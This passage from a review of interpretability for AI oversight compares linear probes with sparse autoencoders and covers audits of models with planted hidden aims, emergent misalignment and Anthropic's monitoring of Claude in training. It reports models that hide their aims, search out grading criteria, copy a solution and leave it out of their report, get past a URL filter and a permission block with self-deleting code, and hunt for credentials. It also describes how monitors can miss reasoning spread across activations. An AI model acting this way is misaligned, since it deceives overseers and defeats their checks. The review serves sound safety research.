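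A linear probe has no reconstruction error that could reveal a problem, and an SAE's error may stay low. In the three-concept example, the new mixture points almost directly away from direction 2. If the dictionary happens to contain a latent pointing the same way as the mixture, the SAE will reconstruct the mixture well, but the latent's label will be wrong for it.

### Computation that no single activation holds

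A model can also split information across tokens so that each piece looks like noise. Suppose a model represents a value s, which is +1 or −1, by storing a random sign r at one token and the product rs at another. Neither is correlated with s, but multiplying them gives s, because r² = 1. An SAE that reads one activation at a time could reconstruct both activations perfectly without revealing s.

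Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a neat code, but it could produce milder versions. A model working on a long task might divide a harmful plan into steps that each look routine. It might spread a calculation over dozens of layers, with intermediate results that mean little by themselves. A backdoor might exist only in the weights until its trigger appears.

The design of a transformer limits how far linear structure can break down. The next token depends only on the final layer's activation at the current position, so anything that affects the model's choice has to affect that activation. But the activation may contain only the decision, without the reasons for it, and in an output of thousands of tokens, each choice may reveal very little.

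Larger models may be able to spread a calculation over more steps. Liu and colleagues expect that beyond 70 billion parameters, as models grow mainly in depth, limits on processing will matter more than limits on storage. They don't claim that this shift makes activations harder to read, but each extra layer gives the model another place to do part of a calculation. Looped designs such as Astra's add steps without adding layers.

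Overseers can respond by reading more than one activation. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compares a linear probe on a single activation with a probe that reads every layer at every token. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the larger probe has almost 30 times as many weights. It needs more labelled examples, but with enough of them it outperforms the smaller one, at least in the Qwen2.5 models, so there is useful information outside the single activation. But the larger probe scores each token separately, smooths the scores and takes the highest, so it wouldn't find a secret split between two tokens.

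### Whether dictionaries keep up with curved features

Even if a large model's features still combine by addition, an SAE may use most of its latents to represent a few of them. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features, with each latent assigned where it reduces the average loss most. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent. For a curved feature, such as the circle representing the days of the week, additional latents may keep reducing the loss. If the curved feature is common enough, its thousandth latent can reduce the average loss more than a rare feature's only latent would.

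In one model of how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scale, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, the number of latents in its dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The loss would still fall as the dictionary grew, so a developer might think the larger dictionary was working.

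Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, and some of their results suggest otherwise. When they trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the centre of a sphere, the SAEs used at least 10,000 latents on some spheres. When the distance varied too, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension, which would mean four for a circle rather than dozens. They also found few latents with nearly identical directions in Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, though there should be many if latents were clustering along curves. But Bhalla and colleagues found many latents covering overlapping parts of curves in Llama, so the problem may be real but smaller than the simulation suggests.

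### The evidence on size

Wu and Wei provide the broadest evidence that linear probes keep working as models grow. They built six datasets of up to a million examples each, on subjects such as truth, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the only difference is whether Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

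They define a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC. For truth in the Qwen2.5 models, the error of the larger type of probe fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, close to this curve:

error = 0.15 × N^−0.22

N is the number of parameters in billions, and each doubling of N multiplies the error by 0.86. In the other families, this factor ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. Linear probes on a single activation followed the same kind of curve. Larger models also needed fewer labels to get halfway from guessing to their best score. The 0.5-billion-parameter model took 8,200 labels, and the 72-billion-parameter model took 240.

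These results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of linear structure below 72 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence that structure becomes more linear with size, because a small model may not have learned where Bruce Darnell served, and a probe cannot recover a fact that the model lacks.

Linear probes may also work better in wider networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two variables through networks with random weights. At a width of about 100, a linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly. But in a random network with 1,024 units, the two variables linearly explained about 20% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99% in a trained one. So a successful probe doesn't show that a variable explains much of the variance in a network's activations.

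This objection is weaker for facts, because a random network contains no information about Bruce Darnell's career. In a language model with very many features, each should account for only a small share of the variance, even if every feature is a direction. Still, wider models give a probe more dimensions to use, so researchers can't attribute all of the improvement to cleaner features.

Other concepts don't follow one trend. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that probes for five personality traits looked much the same in models from 2 to 8 billion parameters, unlike earlier work in which representations of geographic coordinates grew stronger with size. Kumar tested whether a probe trained on one of three kinds of deception worked on the others. The average AUROC was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become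 more distinct as models grow, but the average fell only in the largest model.

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception is a single direction, because the direction along which activations varied most scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That isn't a fair test of the linear hypothesis, since the full probe is also a single direction and scored at least 0.998 on the kind of deception it was trained on. The poor transfer between the three kinds of deception is better evidence that no single direction covers them all.

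The evidence on SAEs is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues needed larger dictionaries for larger models, and Bolik and colleagues measured a loss of latents that persisted in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The largest model in these comparisons of probes has 72 billion parameters. Leading companies don't publish the size of their flagship models, but one with a trillion parameters would be 14 times as large. Extending Wu and Wei's curve to that size gives an error of about 0.033. They have shown that such curves usually predict the error of the next larger model in a family, but that is a much smaller increase in size. Their models also had no chat training, whereas companies train their flagships much further.

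### Why linearity might persist or fade

The best reason to expect linear structure at any size is that every layer begins by taking dot products. The next layer can directly use a feature stored as a direction, but it needs further steps to unpack one stored in a more complicated form. Training should therefore favour directions, regardless of the model's size. The last step, which takes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for each token, is also the same in small and large models.

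A large model doesn't have to give up directions for lack of room. Garg and colleagues show that the number of features a layer can store and read linearly grows exponentially with its width, as long as few are active at once. Larger and smaller models also learn from similar text with similar methods. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work by Huh and colleagues, who found that more capable models have more similar representations. They argue that deep networks favour simple solutions and that scale strengthens this preference. Anthropic's steering of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that some concepts are still directions in a frontier model.

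Even if different models have similar representations, those representations could share a complicated form as easily as a simple one. The next layer also doesn't need to read every feature. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only as many linear read-outs as it has neurons, so it must do more than extract features one by one. Training favours representing information as directions when the next layer uses it immediately. This pressure is much weaker for information that the model uses only many layers later, or only in combination with something else, and a deeper model has more steps in which to decode it. A more capable model may also process more things at once, which is the change that makes Garg and colleagues' limits most restrictive.

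These arguments are compatible if larger models still represent common concepts as directions but do more of their reasoning through relations and sequences of steps. Probes for harmful requests would then keep improving as models grow, while a complete list of features would explain less of what the models do.

Researchers could test whether linear structure breaks down with scale by training a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations from models of different sizes and checking whether the gap in their performance grows with model size. Kumar made this comparison and found almost no gap in models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. But both probes were nearly perfect on that dataset, so there was little room for a gap.

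## Do sparse features detect harm better than simpler methods?

An overseer can monitor a model for harm using an SAE's latents or a linear probe trained on the same activations. An SAE takes far more compute to train, so it is only worth using if its latents do something the probe can't. Several teams have compared the two since 2025, and when people could specify the harm in advance, the probe usually detected it better.

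### What a fair comparison requires

In a fair comparison, every method uses the same model, labelled examples and test. Researchers usually build a detector from latents by picking the few whose average strength differs most between harmful and harmless examples, then fitting a classifier to them. A linear probe uses the whole activation instead. Researchers can also ask a language model whether a text is harmful, or count the words in it.

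The encoder computes latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks, and they lose whatever ends up in the reconstruction error. But they might make it easier to learn a detector. A linear probe has a weight for each of the activation's thousands of entries, so it can easily pick up chance patterns in its training data. A detector that uses five latents is less likely to do this, provided the latents stand for real concepts.

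A detector can learn accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples, and an ordinary test may not reveal them. When Google DeepMind researchers gathered harmful and harmless requests, they found that only the harmless ones included questions. A detector could have scored well by relying on question marks, and it would have done just as well on a test set from the same sources. Only unfamiliar data can expose this kind of mistake. Testing on such data matters more for safety than for most uses, because people keep inventing jailbreaks that weren't in the detector's training data.

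Researchers can also overestimate SAEs by trying many and reporting whichever does best on the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by choosing the best method for each task on separate validation data and testing only that one. It does this once with SAE detectors among the options and once without, then compares the results. To avoid a similar problem with reworded prompts, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps all versions of a prompt in the same part of the data and uses only the original versions to choose the latents and set the alarm threshold.

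### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, and they expected sparse features to work better than simpler methods on unfamiliar requests.

The researchers took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and wrapped some of the harmful ones in jailbreaks. They also made some alarming requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. For the unfamiliar test, they used other datasets, two jailbreaks they had left out of the training data, and new ways of making a request innocent, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. This gave them 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

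The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0, the highest possible, on familiar requests and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent fit even the training examples well. A detector with about 20 latents classified familiar requests nearly perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

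The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Compared with probes on the original activations, these scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test requests and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests. Testing it only on familiar requests would have shown almost no loss.

The probe was hard for an SAE to beat because its score of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement. The team had also used latents to find the question-mark problem and fixed the data before training the probe, which probably helped the probe. "Harmful intent" may not correspond to a few simple concepts in the model, since it depends partly on what the people writing the labels consider harmful. But if the label is that arbitrary, it is surprising that the probe transferred so well.

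Another possible explanation is that the original hope was mistaken, and limiting a detector to a few latents does not favour the relevant ones. An SAE can have a clean latent for question marks as easily as one for violence.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind responded by deprioritising fundamental SAE research. They say their own result alone wouldn't have justified this, but other teams had found similar problems with detection, steering and removing knowledge from models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE latents at detecting deceptive behaviour. The DeepMind team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks where they beat simple methods. They still expected SAEs to help with unexplained failures.

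### Scarce and corrupted labels

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE detectors with five standard methods, including the usual linear probe and a small neural network. They used 113 tasks because a single task can suit a method badly. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran most of the tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

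With up to 1,024 training examples and a balanced mix of labels, an SAE detector did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Yet making SAE detectors available slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then tried conditions in which they thought latents would help more:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one answer much rarer than the other, down to 5% of the examples.
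- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.

Latents did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, they often did worse than the linear probe. One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

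Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that latents were slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had mostly read only the last token. When Kantamneni's group tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which latents won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they compared latents with a probe that learns which tokens to focus on, so more than half the wins had depended on a weak baseline. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni's group says that this happened repeatedly, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

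They also point out that even a perfect list of a model's features might make detection only slightly easier, so when an SAE does worse than a probe, that doesn't prove its latents differ from the model's features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations whose true features are known. On the 4,096 most common features, linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Vague labels can't explain that gap. But the probes were trained on more than a million labelled activations, which is more labelled examples than any overseer has of deception.

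Latents can also perform badly on unfamiliar combinations of concepts in artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 1,000 concepts and varied how many were active at once. As the number grew, the linear probe's AUROC on new combinations fell from 0.97 to 0.88, while the SAEs' fell towards 0.5, which is no better than guessing. They caution that this measure favours the probe because it learns from the labels and the SAEs don't.

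### Choosing a latent by its name

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents detect the concepts they are named after. They took 500 concept names for each of four layers from the public list for Gemma Scope's SAEs. A language model then wrote texts that contained each concept and texts that didn't, including some that used a related word in a different sense. The researchers also tried to make the Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers. A language model judged every answer and gave it three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

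| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent picked using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Latent picked by name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A latent picked by name was a poor detector of the concept in its name. When the researchers instead used 144 labelled examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the shortfall came from choosing by name, since the dictionaries usually contained a much better latent. An overseer who searches a dictionary for "deception" and monitors whichever latent comes up is using the method in the bottom row. To choose a better latent, they would need labelled examples, which they could use to train a probe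 instead.

Counting words scored 0.914, which is a reason not to read too much into the differences between the top scores. A score that high means the concept is visible in the vocabulary, so the test provides little evidence about detecting dangers that a model keeps out of its text. A prompted language model also did well, but it can judge only what it reads.

The methods ranked very differently on steering. Prompting was easily the best, which is unsurprising because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the latents did.

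Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to latents because it relied on poor names for them. They matched latents to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the latents then scored about as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model with little compute. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. The latents still scored below prompting.

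This confirms that the dictionaries contain useful latents with bad names. It doesn't help much when an overseer has chosen a danger in advance, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that matched best and dropped the rest. They also required each concept to appear in at least 50 posts, which might exclude rare dangers. Finding the right latent once again required labelled data.

### Known and unknown targets

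In all these tests, researchers begin with a concept and measure how well a method detects or controls it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this explains why SAEs keep doing worse than simpler methods. They recommend SAEs for tasks where the goal is to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. The concept might be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

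For example, nobody had set out to look for question marks in the DeepMind data, but a latent for them was one of the best at separating the two sets of requests.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two more faulty datasets in the same way. One is a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on bad grammar often conflicted with the labels, and the latent was often right. The combined vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences, though an earlier check by native speakers had found 13% disagreement. The other dataset mixed human writing with ChatGPT text. A latent that fired mostly on punctuation told them apart with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

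But the researchers later found both faults with an ordinary linear probe, so latents weren't necessary for either discovery. For the ChatGPT dataset, they ran the probe on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it responded most to punctuation. Latents still have some practical advantages. A probe blends everything that separates two groups into one direction, while latents can show several differences separately. On the mislabelled sentences, the grammar latent was also more accurate than the linear probe, which had learned from the faulty labels.

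These successes also relied on labels. The researchers already knew which headlines people had clicked on and which requests were harmful, and the "unknown" part was what set these apart from the rest. An overseer could do the same after an incident by comparing transcripts in which a model deleted its logs with transcripts in which it didn't. Before any incident, the overseer would have no transcripts of the first kind to compare.

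### Detecting harm without harmful examples

One way around this is to learn what safe activity looks like and flag anything that doesn't fit. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) do this with latents in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They expect it to work because similar texts activate many of the same latents, so each kind of safe text uses only a small part of the dictionary.

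Their simpler method starts with about 206,000 safe examples. It computes the latents for each one and sorts the examples into clusters. It then keeps only the latents that fire most often across the whole safe set, which is a small fraction of the dictionary. For a new example, it finds the nearest cluster and adds up how far each of these latents is from its average in that cluster:

s(**x**) = Σᵢ |fᵢ − μᵢ|

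Here fᵢ is the strength of latent i on the new example and μᵢ is its average strength in the cluster. A high score means the example is unusual. A more elaborate version learns which latents to keep in each cluster, adjusts the SAE to fit that cluster, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. They compared them with methods that use no SAE, including a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the safe activations as a set of overlapping clouds. These are the averages for the five larger models they tested, which have 8 to 26 billion parameters:

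| Method | Needs harmful examples? | AUROC | Harm caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.986 | 94% |
| Latents, elaborate version | No | 0.909 | 62% |
| Latents, simple version | No | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture, no SAE | No | 0.903 | 61% |

The latents detected unlabelled harm, which the earlier comparisons had not shown. But the mixture model did almost exactly as well without an SAE. Both were far behind the linear probe, and if the danger is rare, a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag far more harmless transcripts than dangerous ones.

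The results were much worse when the harmless test examples included two kinds of text that were missing from the safe set. The simple version's AUROC then ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. In three of them it was below 0.5, so the detector scored harmless examples higher than harmful ones more often than not. It had learned to recognise unfamiliar text, which is usually harmless. The energy score of Suresh and colleagues could have the same problem, because it also measures how unusual an input is.

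Chen and colleagues fixed this by adjusting the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. Both versions then scored between 0.962 and 0.990. The elaborate version beat the mixture model in five of the six models and the linear probe in all six. This is the best result for latents in any of these comparisons, although the comparison with the probe is fair only if the probe could also train on the new harmless examples. The result suggests that latents might help when labels are scarce, but the adjustment requires examples of the harm, so this no longer tests whether latents can detect an unknown danger.

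Any method of this kind also depends on the examples assumed to be safe actually being safe. If a model had deceived people in some of them without anyone noticing, the detector would learn to treat that deception as normal.

### When losing to a probe matters

On current evidence, the best choice depends mainly on what the overseer already has:

| Task | Best choice so far |
|---|---|
| Detect a known danger, with varied labelled examples | Linear probe |
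| Detect a known danger that shows in the text, without examples | Prompted language model |
| Make a model express a chosen concept | Prompting |
| Explain why two groups of texts differ | Latents are convenient, but a probe can find some of the same differences |
| Flag unusual activity using only safe examples | Latents and methods without an SAE are about equal |

Latents could still be useful for discovery even if simpler methods detect harm better. Suppose a latent fires on 30% of the transcripts in which a model hides its mistakes. It would miss 70% of them if used as an alarm, but an investigator with ten such transcripts would have a 97% chance of seeing it fire at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), if the cases are independent.

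The investigator still has to pick it out from the other latents. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 131 would pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by chance. Checking the candidates against new transcripts would remove most of these false positives.

The losses do count against discovery when they happen because the SAE has left something out. An investigator can get a hint from a weak latent but not from a missing one. The DeepMind team's probes on reconstructions are therefore worrying, because they show that an SAE can discard the information that matters in an unfamiliar situation. The artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, in which three of the four SAE designs found fewer than a tenth of the features, are worrying too.

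Once a search turns up a real problem, researchers can collect and label examples of it and train a linear probe, which will usually detect the problem better than the latent that led them to it.

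## What audits of real models have found with features

Auditors can search a model for problems that nobody has specified in advance. SAEs should suit this kind of open-ended search. Researchers can test the auditors' methods by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether anyone finds it. Developers also audit models before releasing them, but nobody knows how many problems those models have.

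### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model it had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B so that other researchers could study it.

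They trained it in three stages. It first learned from artificial documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, leaving out five of them. Finally, they trained it to resist questions about its aim. According to the documents, reward models also give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flawed training affects a model's behaviour, so a model seeking high scores would have a reason not to admit this.

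The finished model also exploited the five biases left out of the second stage, which suggests it had learned a general aim rather than a set of habits. It almost never disclosed that aim, even when the questioner already knew it. Two ways of bypassing the chat format failed on the new model, although in the original study they had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples.

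Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They added up each latent's activation on the marker that opens the model's reply and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One, latent 30277, fired where the model was exploiting a bias, such as by quoting a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places or urging someone to vote. It also fired on the artificial documents. These habits have little in common except the secret aim, so the latent is good evidence that the model had connected them.

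An auditor could easily have missed it, though. In the ordinary Llama model, latent 30277 fires mostly on chemistry and other technical text, including some on machine learning, so a name based on those texts wouldn't suggest a hidden aim. The researchers also knew the secret when they spotted the pattern, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't know it.

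In the original game, the SAE was also trained on the artificial documents, which gave it a better chance of learning latents for the biases. A developer could train an SAE on its own training data in the same way. But the documents describe the biases in plain words, so a developer with access to them could also search them directly.

*When are concealment features learned*, a later study of the Llama version, compared 3,573 pairs of replies in which one reply concealed the aim and the other confessed it. It found 43 latents that were consistently more active in the concealing replies. Two of them are named for deflecting a question, one by showing appreciation and the other by giving a standard self-description. Neither name indicates what the model is hiding. An auditor also couldn't make this comparison if the model never confessed.

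### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test with one planted objective can't show how often SAEs help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in four ways, using either documents about the behaviour or example conversations, and either a weaker or a stronger method of training the model not to confess.

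The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each tool:

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
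| Having the model write the user's next message, from varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote the varied prompts for the three best tools. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chatting.

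SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, listed the most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens where those latents had no common theme. General prompts might never relate to a secret loyalty, so the relevant latents may not have been active.

Other tools that use activations helped with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker defence against confessing, the five internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. For models trained on example conversations, the tools made almost no difference.

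Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent find the answer. The agent sometimes underused the tool, failed to pick out the useful results or didn't form a guess from them. A better auditor might get more out of the same latents, so the benchmark measures how well current SAE tools work for a small AI agent more than it measures what the dictionary contains.

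Anthropic has also planted problems in models to test the audit it uses before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and with only three cases the miss rate could be as high as 63%. The success of the whole audit also isn't evidence that any one method in it works.

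### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

SAEs have done better when researchers could compare a model before and after something went wrong. In emergent misalignment, training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it malicious in unrelated situations. For instance, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

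Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on some of its original training text. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each.
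3. They kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect, named "toxic persona", fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions give fewer. In the experiments, its strength also rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine latents represent sarcasm.

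The researchers started with known misconduct and prompts that brought it out, so the problem was already visible in the model's behaviour. In some cases it was also visible in the written reasoning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, it sometimes wrote that it was adopting a "bad boy persona".

The latent gave two warnings that the main behavioural test missed. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent became substantially more active, but the model's misalignment score stayed at 0%. Malicious answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached between 25% and 75%. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the same test.

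Broader tests showed that the cheating model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the warning was justified. The 5% result is harder to interpret. The models may have been slightly misaligned in a way the test didn't detect, or the latent may have responded to the bad examples without any change in how the models would behave. A developer would want to know about the bad examples in either case, but the models would have hidden misalignment only in the first.

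Wang and colleagues also asked whether the method could find a problem nobody had noticed. They ranked the latents again using only the training texts, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. Someone would have had to recognise them in that list, which seems feasible. But the researchers don't know how the steering step would work without prompts that bring out the misconduct. They also point out that short, narrow training makes the relevant change stand out, whereas realistic training could change much more of the model and might require different tools.

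Researchers outside OpenAI have since found similar latents in four open-weight models (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). When they steered aligned models with single latents, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering the misaligned models the other way returned them almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for likely sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

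This is unusually strong support for an SAE finding because it doesn't depend on one company's model or dictionary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a comparison with matched random directions as mandatory in such experiments because of superposition. When features overlap, pushing the model in almost any direction could disturb several of them.

### Monitoring Claude during training

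In February 2026, Anthropic used SAE latents, among other methods, to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Two months later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The system card describes the company's first large-scale monitoring of activations during training.

Anthropic began with a list of concerns, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating to get a higher reward. It found latents for each concern using pairs of contrasting examples, which should work better than choosing latents by name. It then regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a latent's peak strength was in the top 1% of a reference set.

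Each latent should therefore flag about one ordinary transcript in 100. If 20 latents fired independently, they would together flag about 18% of ordinary transcripts. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the groups where a latent had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

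Anthropic gives three examples:

| What the model did | A latent that fired |
|---|---|
| Searched the computer's files for the grading criteria, and found them | "Strategic manipulation" |
| Used a computer's application finder to run commands that its own tools didn't allow | "Security bypass" |
| Emptied some files because a bug had left it without a tool to delete them | "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" |

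All three actions were visible in the transcripts, and the latents made it easier to find those transcripts in a much larger set. The third action might have been hard to find any other way, because emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could make it behave worse elsewhere, as in emergent misalignment.

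These examples come from one company's analysis of its own model, and they don't show how often the method misses problems. If no latent had fired on a worrying transcript, this pipeline wouldn't have passed it to a reviewer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties", but an audit that missed a problem could report the same result.

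Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems it found through this monitoring, but never used the latents as a direct training signal. This mostly follows Amodei's advice to keep interpretability out of training.

Anthropic had changed its tools by June 2026, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. It used probes to monitor every transcript during most of the later stages of training. An AI investigator then examined the worst transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into short descriptions.

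Probes can have misleading names too. One named "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model had found the reference solution to its task and copied from it. The model's written reasoning already showed that it had chosen to use the solution, but the model didn't mention this in its final report.

In another case, the model had been told not to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, it wrote that it was just checking whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into pieces. The NLA described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". An engineer could have recognized the trick from the command, but someone who read only the model's explanation might have believed it.

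### What the latents contributed to investigations

Anthropic also used SAEs to investigate incidents it already knew about. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a coding task, and the user insisted that it had done it before. The model searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory. A latent for unsafe or risky code was most active when the model suggested tools to do this.

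When Anthropic turned this latent down, the model stopped hunting for credentials and tried ordinary methods. The model also stopped when Anthropic turned the latent up, but then it called the task unsafe and refused. The researchers think the latent represents both the risky action and something like disapproval of it. In some other situations, a moderate increase made misconduct more likely and a larger one made it less likely. So an overseer couldn't assume that the model was more likely to act unsafely when a latent for unsafe code was more active.

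Anthropic also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during later training, so tests on an early version may not apply to the finished model. When the researchers investigated why training had made some misconduct more common, they sometimes learned more by searching the training data for key phrases than by examining the latents.

The most worrying incidents were two cover-ups in early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic hasn't seen this behaviour in the final version. In the first, the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to change. It found a way to run code with greater privileges by putting it in a settings file, and it designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model wrote that this was to keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic calls technically plausible. As the model ran the clean-up commands, latents for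 strategic manipulation fired.

The model's own text already described the method as "sneaky", so a careful reader would have been suspicious. The latents were additional evidence against the innocent explanation, but they don't rule it out, because a latent for manipulation might also activate when an engineer's code deletes its own temporary files for a good reason.

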